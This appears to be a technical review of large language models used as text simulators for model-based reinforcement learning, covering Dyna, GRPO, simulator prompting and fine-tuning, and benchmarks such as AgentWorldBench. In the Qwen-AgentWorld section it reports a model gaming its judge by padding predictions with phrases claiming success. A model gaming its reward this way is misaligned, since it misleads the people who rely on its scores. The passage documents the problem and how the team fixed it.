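# Large language models as simulators for model-based reinforcement learning: simulated trajectories and latent world representations

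## Model-based reinforcement learning and the place of language models in it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, which may be a game, a website, a terminal or a robot's surroundings, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions (usually a neural network), to increase the total reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also has a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next. The agent can then use these predictions to practise or plan, and spend less time in the environment itself.

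Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks with billions of parameters, trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have begun to use them as world models because that text contains a lot of information about how kitchens, websites and computer terminals behave. An agent might benefit from this information before it takes its first action.

### A household text game

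In an invented text game, the player starts in a kitchen with a closed cupboard, a closed drawer and a sink. The hall next door has a table, and the task is to put a clean mug on it. The mug starts out dirty, and the program hides it at random in the cupboard or the drawer at the start of each game. There are eight commands: open cupboard, open drawer, open valve, take mug, wash mug, go to hall, go to kitchen, put mug on table. A rule specific to this house is that the tap runs only after the player has opened a valve under the sink. The game prints a line of text after each command and gives a reward of 1 when the clean mug reaches the table and 0 at every other step. If the mug is in the cupboard, the shortest solution takes six commands.

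If the game printed the full condition of the house every time, it would be a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each next state s′ given the current state s and action a, a reward function, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the house reached that state. A transition is a single step (state, action, reward, next state). A rollout is a trajectory that alternates the policy's actions with the environment's responses. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a six-command solution has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and a ten-command solution about 0.39, so discounting favours the shorter one.

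However, the game does not print everything. It prints the same description of a closed drawer whether or not there is a mug inside, so the same text can describe several situations that require different commands. Murphy (2025), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this case as a partially observable MDP, in which the environment has a hidden state and the agent receives only an observation that depends on it.

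The usual remedy is to let the policy depend on all observations and actions so far, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes as the history h = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ). If the agent has already found the cupboard empty, it can infer from the history that the mug is in the drawer. Zhu adds that history is useful even when nothing is hidden, because past transitions help to identify which environment the agent is in. For example, a failed attempt to wash the mug is evidence about this particular tap.

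### Learning with and without a model

Model-free methods improve the policy, or an estimate of each action's return, directly from experience, and they need a lot of it. Murphy notes that strong model-free agents for Atari video games use millions of frames, or many days of play, while people reach the same level in minutes. OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

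Sample efficiency refers to how much real interaction an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Steps inside a world model do not count as real interaction, but they do take computing time. This time can be substantial when the model is an LLM, so a very sample-efficient method may still require a lot of computation.

In the simplest model-based scheme, the agent learns transition probabilities and rewards from recorded trajectories, then derives a policy from the learned model. The new policy may reach states that the recordings don't cover, where the model's predictions are unreliable, so the policy learns the wrong behavior. Small errors also compound over a long rollout. Most methods therefore repeat a cycle of gathering real experience, improving the model, and improving the policy.

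The classic version is Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. Its distinctive feature is that the policy learns from real and imagined transitions together. In the simplest form, as Murphy sets it out, the agent keeps a table Q(s, a) of the return it expects from each action in each state. It takes one real step and updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

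where η is a learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. It then stores the observed result in its model. Before the next real step it draws N state-action pairs from past experience, looks up what the model predicts for each, and applies the same update to those predictions.

In the mug game, Dyna saves real steps by using imagined updates to pass value back to earlier commands. Suppose the mug is always in the cupboard, η is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent has just found the six-command solution by chance. Only the last command has gained any value, because when the agent updated the earlier ones, the states they led to still had a value of zero. If the agent repeats the solution, each further game passes the value back by one command, so the first command reaches its correct value of 0.59 only in the sixth game. With Dyna, five imagined updates in the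 right order give it that value after the first game. If the updates are drawn at random, Dyna needs more than five of them, but no additional real steps.

Murphy points out that this tabular, deterministic Dyna amounts to replaying stored experience, so its model can only reproduce what the agent has already seen. A model that generalises can also predict the results of commands the agent has never tried in a given state. A pretrained language model could be useful here because it will produce a prediction for any command, but this is also dangerous because nothing in the prediction marks it as a guess. Murphy cites an argument by Lai and colleagues that training should raise the share of real data over time, because otherwise the model's limitations will limit the policy.

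Dyna uses the model to train a policy in advance, which Murphy calls background planning. In the alternative, decision-time planning, the agent tries out candidate action sequences in the model before each action, scores them, and carries out the first action of the best one. Then it reads the real response and plans again. An exhaustive search six commands deep in the mug game would cover 8⁶, or 262,144, sequences. Sampling only 50 sequences still takes 300 model calls to choose one command, and an LLM has to generate each response token by token.

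In return, planning makes the agent more flexible, since it can learn the model from data without rewards and later plan for any reward. Real observations also keep correcting the plan, whereas a policy trained on a faulty model keeps the fault in its weights until further training removes it.

### How PPO and GRPO turn rewards into updates

When the policy is a language model, its actions are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most training of such policies in this literature uses one of two related algorithms. Both start from rollouts and estimate each action's advantage, A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected.

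Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its expectation from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the return. It then compares the new policy with the one that made the rollouts, through the ratio ρ of the probabilities they assign to the same action, and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clipping keeps each update small. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value or a bad action's falls below 0.8 times.

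Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, keeps the clipping but does not use a critic. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, often about eight, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the mug task succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token of a successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of a failed one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the attempts.

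Murphy names two drawbacks of GRPO. It gives the same credit to every step of an attempt, useful or not. It also needs to restart the environment from the same initial state for each attempt, which is easy for a maths question but much harder for a live system that retains the effects of the agent's earlier actions. A text simulator avoids the second problem because the same opening text can start any number of rollouts. But neither formula distinguishes real rewards from simulated ones, so if a simulator wrongly reports a clean mug on the table, the update reinforces the actions that led to that report.

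### From the next token to the next state

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Zhu shows how little has to change for this to become a world model. Write a trajectory out as one long text: the task, the first observation, the first action, the second observation, and so on. Where the next tokens belong to an action, next-token prediction is a policy. Where they belong to an observation, it is a model of the environment's dynamics. If the text also records rewards, then the world model is

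p(next state, reward | history, action) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | history, action, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the x's are the tokens that spell out the next state and the reward. Under partial observability the "next state" here is in practice the next observation. To train such a model on recorded transitions, one maximises the logarithm of this probability over the recordings, which is the ordinary language-modelling objective applied to only part of the text.

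In the mug game, the input would be everything printed so far plus the command to wash the mug. With the valve still shut, the correct continuation is something like "Nothing comes out of the tap. Reward: 0." A model trained on text about ordinary kitchens but not this one would probably predict that the mug is now clean. Zhu makes the general point that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting what an action will do, and that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long horizons.

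In a looser sense, every language model is already a world model. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper, treats the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token as the action. The transition is then trivial, because it just appends the token, and Dubois accepts that everything of interest is in the policy. This is formally correct but of little help to an agent in a kitchen, whose actions are commands and whose states are conditions of the house. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, gives a definition closer to what such an agent needs. It defines a world model as one that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a text describing the state after that action. This definition leaves out the reward, which then has to come from somewhere else.

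Dubois gives a reason to start from a language model, which is that text is much more plentiful than experience with recorded actions. He estimates that there are roughly 10¹³ tokens of internet text, but only roughly 10⁹ samples of such experience from instrumented environments.

### Three different things called a language-model world model

The literature uses the phrase for systems that have little in common beyond the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

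Some are transformers that researchers train from scratch on recordings of one game. The best-known example is the one in IRIS, an agent for Atari games. These networks predict the next code in a sequence much as a language model predicts the next word, but they are not trained on text and learn about the game only from the recordings.

An LLM simulator is a pretrained language model that generates the next state as text, either from a prompt alone or after further training on transitions. Researchers use it for the general knowledge it gained in pretraining.

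In a code world model, a language model writes a program, for instance in Python, that predicts the next state. Li and colleagues call the language model the author of the world model. Murphy describes two such systems, GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder. GIF-MCTS starts from a description of the task and about ten recorded trajectories, and has the language model extend, improve and debug candidate programs until they reproduce the recordings. WorldCoder learns while the agent plays, and sends each failed prediction back to the language model so that it can repair the program. The finished program runs far faster than an LLM, and people can read it. However, GIF-MCTS has been limited to deterministic, fully observed environments, which excludes the mug game.

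| | Source of its knowledge | What computes the next state | How it could come to include the valve rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | Transitions from this one environment | The network | From enough recorded attempts to wash the mug |
| LLM simulator | General text, sometimes with transitions added | The language model, token by token | From the prompt or from recorded transitions; general text suggests the wrong rule |
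| Code world model | General text, checked against transitions | An ordinary program | As a line of code, added after a wrong prediction |

### The 2024 survey and its evidence

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the uses of LLMs in reinforcement learning into four roles: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator. The generator role includes world models, which the survey divides into two types. A "trajectory rolloutor" generates trajectories step by step for the agent to learn from or plan with. A "dynamics representation learner" predicts a latent representation of the future, which is a vector or a set of learned codes that people can't read as text.

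Cao and colleagues define LLMs as transformer-based language models with billions of parameters, trained on massive amounts of text, but five of their seven examples involve no language. For the trajectory role, they list two Atari transformers, IRIS and TWM, along with TransDreamer and a method by Seo and colleagues that pretrains on videos without action labels. For the representation role, they list Masked World Models, which learns from partly hidden images, and two systems that do involve language, Dynalang and LanGWM. None of the seven uses a pretrained language model to write out the next state.

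Cao and colleagues write in their survey that LLMs can simulate complex environment dynamics with high fidelity and so make model-based reinforcement learning more sample-efficient. They cite two works for this claim, neither of which provides evidence about language models: the original Dreamer paper, whose world model is a recurrent latent dynamics model, and a general review of deep learning and world models.

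IRIS, one of the systems whose results Cao and colleagues report, outperformed humans in 10 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It reduces the interaction it needs by learning more from each hour in the game it has to master. An LLM simulator is supposed to reduce interaction by supplying knowledge from its pretraining text that the agent would otherwise have to learn by playing. The first method can save a lot of interaction even where the second saves none, or adds to it because the general knowledge is wrong for the environment. Cao and colleagues list the poor fit between an LLM's abstract knowledge and the requirements of a specific environment as a main limitation.

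Elsewhere in the survey, Cao and colleagues describe one result that does concern pretrained knowledge. Nottingham and colleagues (2023) had an LLM propose a sequence of subgoals for crafting an item in the game Minecraft, and the agent checked and corrected the sequence as it played. Cao and colleagues report that this improved sample efficiency by an order of magnitude over traditional methods. This is good evidence that a language model's knowledge can replace real interaction. However, the model supplied an outline of the task that the agent could test, whereas a simulator has to predict the result of each action correctly.

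The mixing of categories continued after 2024. Murphy adopts the four roles, but his example under "LLMs as world models" is UniSim, which generates video with a diffusion model. He also writes that prompting a pretrained model to act as p(s′ | s, a) "rarely works out of the box". Most experiments that test LLM simulators are newer than Cao and colleagues' survey. Li and colleagues date the rapid growth of work on text world models to 2025 and after.

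## How a language model is made to predict the next state

An LLM simulator for the mug game has to write what the real game would print after each command. Its accuracy depends on what its prompt contains and how much it has been trained on the game.

### One prediction, from prompt to score

A typical prompt follows the layout in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report on language models that simulate terminals, websites, phones and other software. The table shows how such a prompt would look for a terminal and for the mug game.

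| Part of the prompt | Terminal | Mug game |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Predict the exact output of a Linux terminal | Predict the line that the game prints next |
| Allowed actions | Keystrokes, and how long to wait after them | The eight commands |
| Initial state | Operating system, installed packages, free disk space | Dirty mug in the drawer, valve shut |
| Demonstrations | A repository download, with the screen output at each step | A few commands with their responses |
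| Simulation instruction (optional) | Let a package download, then run out of disk space while unpacking it | Put the mug in the cupboard this time |
| History and new action | All keystrokes and outputs so far, then the new keystrokes | All commands and responses so far, then "wash mug" |

The model then writes the next observation, and some systems have it write more. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, also have the model predict the reward and whether the game has ended. In the mug game, the simulator would add "Finished: no" after the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, have the model add a single digit, 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. A 0 can mean that the agent has failed or that it hasn't finished yet.

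The initial state matters most when the environment hides things from the agent. *From Word to World* gives the simulator a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld, a household text game, and in SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory. This description includes things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The simulator gets no such description in TextWorld, a generator of text adventures, or in WebShop, a simulated online shop with a large catalogue.

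Some environments are too large to fit in a prompt. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company workspace with millions of files. Its simulator sends read-only queries to the real workspace before it predicts the next state, and uses each answer to decide what to look up next.

To score a simulator, researchers cut off a recorded trajectory at some step and put the real history and the next real action in the prompt. They then compare the simulator's output with what the environment returned at that step. Because the history is always real, the simulator's earlier mistakes don't affect its later predictions, although they would in a rollout.

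### The whole state or only the change

A simulator can write out the complete next state or only what the action changed. Wang, Todd and colleagues tried both formats with GPT-4 on 31 short text games about science and everyday knowledge. They wrote each state as a structured list of about ten objects with their properties, and tested 2,954 transitions, including some that left the state unchanged.

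With human-written rules in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly predicted 59.9% of the steps that changed the state when it wrote full states, and 51.6% when it wrote only the changes. On steps that changed nothing, it did better writing only changes (73.9%) than full states (63.5%), because the correct list of changes is empty, while the full format requires GPT-4 to copy every property correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did worse with the change format on changing steps because that format is more complicated. The gap on those steps is weak evidence against the format, because it almost disappeared when a language model had written the rules (59.0% against 59.5%).

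The case for predicting only changes is stronger for web pages. Li and colleagues note in their survey that a page can take up thousands of tokens, while a click usually alters only a handful of its elements. A short description such as "the basket now contains one item" may be enough for an agent to choose between two clicks, but the agent needs a whole page to continue a rollout. DynaWeb, one of the systems in the survey, therefore predicts the change and then applies it to the old page. WebDreamer, another web agent, uses only descriptions of changes. These worked about as well as full pages for short plans, but their quality fell fastest as the plans got longer.

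Predicting the full next state therefore suits text games and program output, where each response is short and the agent needs all of it. For large pages, it is better to predict only the changes, especially when the agent is just comparing a few possible actions.

### Prompting an existing model

The easiest simulator to build is an existing model with a good prompt. It requires no training, and the prompt can include rules that the model would get wrong if it relied on general text, such as the one about the valve.

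Without rules, GPT-4's accuracy in Wang and colleagues' games fell from 59.9% to 54.1% on steps where the state changed, in the full-state format. Its accuracy in predicting the reward and the end of the game fell much further, from 92.1% with rules written by a language model to 61.5%. This makes sense, since general knowledge about kitchens doesn't include what earns points in a particular game.

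GPT-4 predicted the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on, better than the changes that followed on their own, such as a cup in the sink filling up. On steps where the state changed, its accuracy was up to 77.1% when it had to predict only the direct effects and at most 49.7% when it had to predict only the changes that followed. Most of its errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge.

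*From Word to World* tested seven models from 2025 and earlier, both without examples and with three examples in the prompt. It measured exact match, the share of predictions in which both the next state and the reward are identical to the recording. On SciWorld, the examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 56.8% to 73.1% and GPT-5's from 13.1% to 49.4%. Without examples, GPT-5 scored far below the small model GPT-4o-mini, which got 40.7%. GPT-5 is unlikely to know less about science, so the examples probably helped mainly by showing how the game words its responses. The examples helped less on WebShop, where no model scored above 66.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell slightly.

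If recordings are available, the prompt can include the ones closest to the current action. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on seven software environments. Another model graded the predictions out of 100. The average score was 69.5 with a plain prompt and 73.8 with five retrieved steps. The paper's full system, Trace2Env, scored 75.9. It turns the recordings into a reference of examples and rules, which the simulator consults while keeping an explicit record of the current state.

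A retrieved step may show the right response format but contain facts from a different session. For example, a file that existed in the recorded session may not exist in the current one. Trace2Env therefore marks some examples as evidence of format only. In the terminal environment, examples raised the score by 2.5 points over a version with only a list of actions and state variables, whereas rules alone gave no improvement. Long and colleagues had a model infer the rules from 20 recordings, so these rules were probably less complete than those in Wang and colleagues' prompts, which came from a game's author or from a model that had read the game's code.

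### Fine-tuning on recorded transitions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to predict the environment's responses in recorded trajectories. The loss for one step is L = − log p(real response | history, action). As before, this probability is a product over the response's tokens, so the loss is a sum of one term per token.

Suppose the recorded response is "Nothing comes out of the tap" but the model predicts a clean mug. It might give "Nothing" a probability of 0.01 and each of the five following words a probability of 0.9. The loss is then about 5.1, of which 4.6 comes from the first word. Training therefore does most to raise the probability of "Nothing", the word that depends on the valve rule.

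*From Word to World* has the most systematic results. It collected successful and failed trajectories from GPT-4o acting in the real environments, 40,000 each for ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld and 70,000 for WebShop. For StableToolBench, which tests single calls to software tools, it used a public set of 160,000 samples. The table compares the exact-match scores of two small fine-tuned models with those of the best prompted model in each environment.

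| Environment | Best prompted model, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| SciWorld | 73.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| WebShop | 66.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 79.1% | 77.2% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% (all models) | 48.9% | 49.3% |

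The small models perform better because they were trained on tens of thousands of trajectories from the same environment. Their near-perfect scores on ALFWorld and SciWorld also depend on having the full initial state in the prompt, which leaves little unknown. In WebShop, search results depend on a catalogue the simulator has no access to, so it has to make up part of the results page.

Exact match counts a correct answer in different words as an error, which lowers the scores on TextWorld and StableToolBench. *From Word to World* therefore calls its TextWorld figures a lower bound. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned models score about 79% when measured by word overlap instead. The best prompted models stay below 15% even on this measure, so wording explains only part of their score of zero on exact match.

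The amount of data a simulator needs depends on the environment. *From Word to World* varied the training set from 1,000 to 160,000 trajectories. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 trajectories in the three text games and at about 70,000 in WebShop, but was still rising at 160,000 in StableToolBench. The benefit of a larger model also varied by environment. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as larger ones in the text games, while larger models continued to improve results in WebShop and StableToolBench.

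These trajectories come from real interaction with the environment, so fine-tuning a simulator takes a lot of real interaction before any agent trains inside it. Sharing data between environments somewhat reduces the amount needed. With only 1,000 trajectories per environment, a model trained on several environments together learned faster than models trained on each one separately, especially in TextWorld and WebShop, though not in StableToolBench.

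Other projects use far more data or avoid the real environment. The survey by Li and colleagues describes WebWorld, which learned from 1.06 million real web trajectories, and Simia, in which a language model simulates the user, the agent and the environment. Simia produced over 90,000 transitions from a few recorded examples, without access to the real system. The drawback is that errors in the language model's simulation of the environment end up in the training data.

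### Filling in blanks instead of writing left to right

The SFT loss above assumes that the model generates a response from beginning to end. This can be awkward if an early part depends on a later one. For example, a delivery record might list the service and the fee before the depot that determines both, so the model has to generate them before it generates the depot.

Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, tests an alternative. A masked diffusion model starts with a response made of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. In training, one hides a random share τ of the tokens in the real response and minimises the average of

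− (1/τ) Σ log p(xₖ | visible tokens, history, actions)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens xₖ. Dividing by τ prevents examples with few hidden tokens from counting too little.

Deshpande fine-tuned diffusion models and ordinary language models on 239,403 trajectories from nine environments. Comparing SDAR-8B, a diffusion model, with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, is particularly informative because SDAR-8B started from Qwen3-8B's weights. On new trajectories from the training environments, SDAR-8B scored 0.81 on ROUGE-L, which measures text overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.57. An ordinary model with 35 billion parameters scored 0.73.

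The advantage did not hold on API-Bank, a set of tool calls from outside the training data, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 and SDAR-8B scored 0.68. The cause of the advantage is uncertain. Deshpande concludes that the left-to-right order is the main bottleneck for language models as simulators, but WeDLM-8B, another diffusion model based on Qwen3-8B, still processes text from left to right internally and beat Qwen3-8B on 11 of 12 measures. Some of the gain must come from another part of the training or generation procedure.

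The simulators also make different errors. When Deshpande used them to train agents, SDAR-8B mentioned things that did not exist in the environment in 3.9% of turns, and an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model did so in 8.7%. But SDAR-8B corrupted unique identifiers in 2.9% of turns, against 0.6% for the ordinary model, and more often repeated a page of results when the agent had asked for the next one.

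### Rewarding correct predictions

SFT raises the probability of the recorded text token by token, but a user wants the whole prediction to be correct. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore follows SFT with reinforcement learning, treating the simulator as the policy. The simulator generates a group of predictions for the same recorded step, each prediction gets a reward based on how well it matches the recording, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely. This needs no new interaction with the environment because the correct answers are already in the data.

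Wu and colleagues used the same text-game transitions as Wang and colleagues, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of this second stage, the training reward was 1 if the predicted state, game reward and end signal were all correct, and 0 otherwise. In another version, they used a training reward that they designed for this task.

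| | Steps that change nothing | Steps that change the state | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| SFT | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| SFT, then 0-or-1 reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| SFT, then task-specific reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The best version's overall score is close to GPT-4's, but most of the improvement is on steps where the correct answer is to copy the old state. On steps that change the state, which an agent has to understand to make progress, the small model is still 18 points behind GPT-4. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity. GRPO may also contribute, because the model gets no training signal from a step when every prediction in the group is wrong.

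For web pages, Wu and colleagues had the model predict only the items that changed. The reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of real changes that the model found. The average F1 score was 49.9% after SFT and rose to 65.1% after training with this reward.

A string comparison takes little compute and is hard to exploit, but it gives the prediction "The tap stays dry" no credit when the recorded text is "Nothing comes out of the tap". Some researchers therefore reward similarity of meaning, either by comparing embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) or by having another language model judge the prediction. CUWM, a simulator of computer screens covered in the survey by Li and colleagues, uses a judge that gives more weight to the parts of the screen that matter most for the agent's decision.

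### When one missing word decides the next action

A prediction can be mostly correct and still be useless to the agent. Suppose an agent searching for a mug opens a drawer that holds a fork, a spoon, a corkscrew and the mug. If the simulator lists everything except the mug, the agent will close the drawer and look elsewhere. The agent would still act correctly if the simulator listed only the mug, even though that prediction leaves out most of the contents.

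In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether common measures can distinguish these cases. They took real observations and removed either irrelevant content or the one object the next action required. A higher score in the table means the damaged text is closer to the original by that measure.

| Measure | Irrelevant content missing | Required object missing |
|---|---|---|
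| Exact match | 0% | 0% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement between the agent's actions | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| BehR | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Exact match scores both versions as complete failures. Word overlap and the GPT-4o judge give a higher score to the version that misleads the agent, because less text is missing from it. The SFT loss has a similar problem with long responses. A WebShop page averages about 350 tokens. If the model gives the decisive word a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.9, that word makes up only about a ninth of the loss, compared with nine tenths in the short response about the tap.

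BehR, or Behavior Consistency Reward, is Huang and colleagues' solution. It uses a second language model, the reference agent, whose weights stay fixed. For each recorded step, the reference agent computes how likely the next recorded action is after the real observation and after the predicted one. The reward is

R = − | ℓ(a* | history, predicted state) − ℓ(a* | history, real state) |

where a* is the recorded next action and ℓ is the average log-probability of its tokens. Say the next action is "take mug" and ℓ is −0.2 after the real text. If the prediction leaves out the mug, ℓ might fall to −3.2, for a reward of −3.0. If it leaves out the cutlery, ℓ might be −0.3, for a reward of −0.1.

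Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also penalises a prediction that makes the right action too obvious. For example, a simulator that adds "here is the mug you need" would make the simulated game easier than the real one.

Huang and colleagues further trained the fine-tuned simulators of *From Word to World* using GRPO with this reward, on 4,321 WebShop steps and 6,000 TextWorld steps. BehR does not compare the predicted text with the recording, but exact match on TextWorld still rose from 64.7% to 73.1% for the Qwen model and from 69.5% to 72.7% for the Llama model. On WebShop, exact match barely changed for Qwen and fell from 77.4% to 76.0% for Llama.

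BehR is mainly meant to make whole rollouts more reliable, and the evidence that it does is positive but limited. When a Qwen3-8B agent used the Qwen simulator of WebShop, the share of its real successes that it could reproduce with actions chosen in the simulator rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 48.3% (14 of 29). This sample is small, and Huang and colleagues trained each simulator only once, so it is unknown how much the results vary between runs.

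BehR is also limited because it accounts for only the next action. If a prediction omits the valve under the sink and the next recorded action is to open the cupboard, the reward hardly changes, even though the agent will need the valve a few commands later.

### How Qwen-AgentWorld combines the methods

*Qwen-AgentWorld* applies these methods on a much larger scale. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained two models on seven kinds of environment: terminals, software engineering, web search, general tool calls, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The larger model has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The training data came from more than 10 million trajectories.

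In the first stage, the model continues pretraining on trajectories and specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and manufacturing. It predicts observations without reasoning first. Many tool responses merely repeat the request, so the Qwen Team measures how many words in each response are new. The team counts all tokens in informative responses towards the loss, but only 5% of those in responses that just repeat the request. The repeated responses stay in the input because later steps may depend on them.

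The second stage is SFT on examples that contain reasoning about the current state followed by a prediction. A general reasoning model wrote three attempts at each of 10,250 steps. A judge chose the best attempt at each step and discarded it if it was poor, which left 7,094 examples.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. A judge compares each prediction with the real observation and scores it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. For some examples, a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. The judge's score has nine times the weight of the program's.

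The Qwen Team also reports that training soon collapsed when the training set contained several steps from the same trajectory, so the final version uses one step from each. The model learned to raise its score from the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which didn't make the simulation more accurate. The team responded with stricter rules for the judge and relied on the program's checks, which such phrases can't influence.

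A simpler reward, based on whether a judge could tell the prediction from the real observation, barely worked. When the two are almost identical, the judge has to guess, so its answer doesn't measure the prediction's quality.

### AgentWorldBench and the limits of rubric scores

To compare simulators, the Qwen Team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 steps from all seven kinds of environment. Each step comes from a strong agent working on an existing benchmark and includes the environment's real response. GPT-5.2 grades every prediction against the real response on the same five criteria, and the average becomes a score out of 100.

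The grading rules are less strict about details that cannot be predicted. The result of a calculation or the contents of a known file must match exactly. A timestamp or process number only has to be in the right format and range, and the version of a preinstalled program only has to be plausible.

In the June 2026 results, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best overall score, 58.71. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no special training as simulators, scored 58.25 and 57.80. Comparing the Qwen Team's models with the versions they started from shows the effect of its training more clearly. The larger model gained 4.0 points, and the smaller one, with 35 billion parameters, gained 8.7. Some of these gains may reflect familiarity with the test, because the reinforcement learning stage rewarded the same five criteria that the benchmark uses.

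The simulators scored lowest on web search, where the best score was 37.82, compared with 68.49 in software engineering and 70.10 in tool calls. A terminal mostly follows fixed rules that a model can learn, but a page of search results depends on what is on the web at that moment. The judge also gives no points for factual accuracy if the results contradict the known answer to the search.

One of the Qwen Team's experiments suggests that some of the improvement has little to do with knowledge of the environment. The team gave a model with no simulator training reinforcement learning on terminal data alone, and its score on web search rose from 20.2 to 32.0. The team attributes this gain to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But terminal sessions contain hardly any information about what a search engine would return, so the model may also have learned how long, detailed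 and cautious a good prediction should be.

In October 2026, Long and colleagues tested newer models and methods on four of the seven environments, using the same judge, and beat the best June score in each. On terminals, GPT-5.6 Sol with Trace2Env scored 65.4, compared with 59.2 in June. They did not test web search.

A score of 58.71 is an average over five criteria, not the percentage of predictions that are correct. It depends on how strict the judge is, and GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three that the Qwen Team tried, although all three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order. The average can hide a fatal error, since a response in perfect format with one wrong fact still gets most of the points. The judge also accepts plausible invented details, such as a compiler's version number, but the agent's next command may work only with the version that is really installed.

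## Training and planning with simulated text trajectories

A language model that predicts the next state can stand in for the environment while an agent trains. During a real task, it can also help the agent compare several actions before taking one.

### The training loop

This loop trains a policy on simulated text alone:

```
 1  repeat until the training budget runs out:
 2      sample a task and an opening state
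 3      for each of 8 attempts:
 4          history ← task, opening state
 5          repeat until the attempt ends or hits the step limit:
 6              action ← sample from the policy, given the history
 7              next state ← sample from the simulator, given history and action
 8              add the action and the next state to the history
 9          reward ← 1 if the attempt completed the task, otherwise 0
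10      compute each attempt's advantage from the 8 rewards
11      update the policy with GRPO
```

With a real environment, line 7 would be a step in that environment, and in line 9 a program would usually check the final state. A simulated game has no final state apart from its text, so line 9 is often another call to a language model, which reads the history and judges whether the agent completed the task. Line 11 changes only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy generated, with the simulator's text serving as input.

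With ten steps per attempt, one pass through the loop takes 80 simulator responses and eight judgements for a single task.

### How tightly to couple the simulator and the policy

In their survey, Li and colleagues sort training methods by how tightly each couples the simulator to the policy. In the loosest coupling, a language model generates trajectories once and the policy learns to imitate them. Simia-SFT, from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), is one such method.

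The simulator can also be coupled more tightly to the policy, responding to each of its actions, as in the loop above. Their second method, Simia-RL, works this way, as does DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*.

The most tightly coupled methods also retrain the simulator as the policy changes. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a web agent. The survey puts *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) in the same group, but that paper describes training the simulator only once, so DynaWeb belongs with DreamGym.

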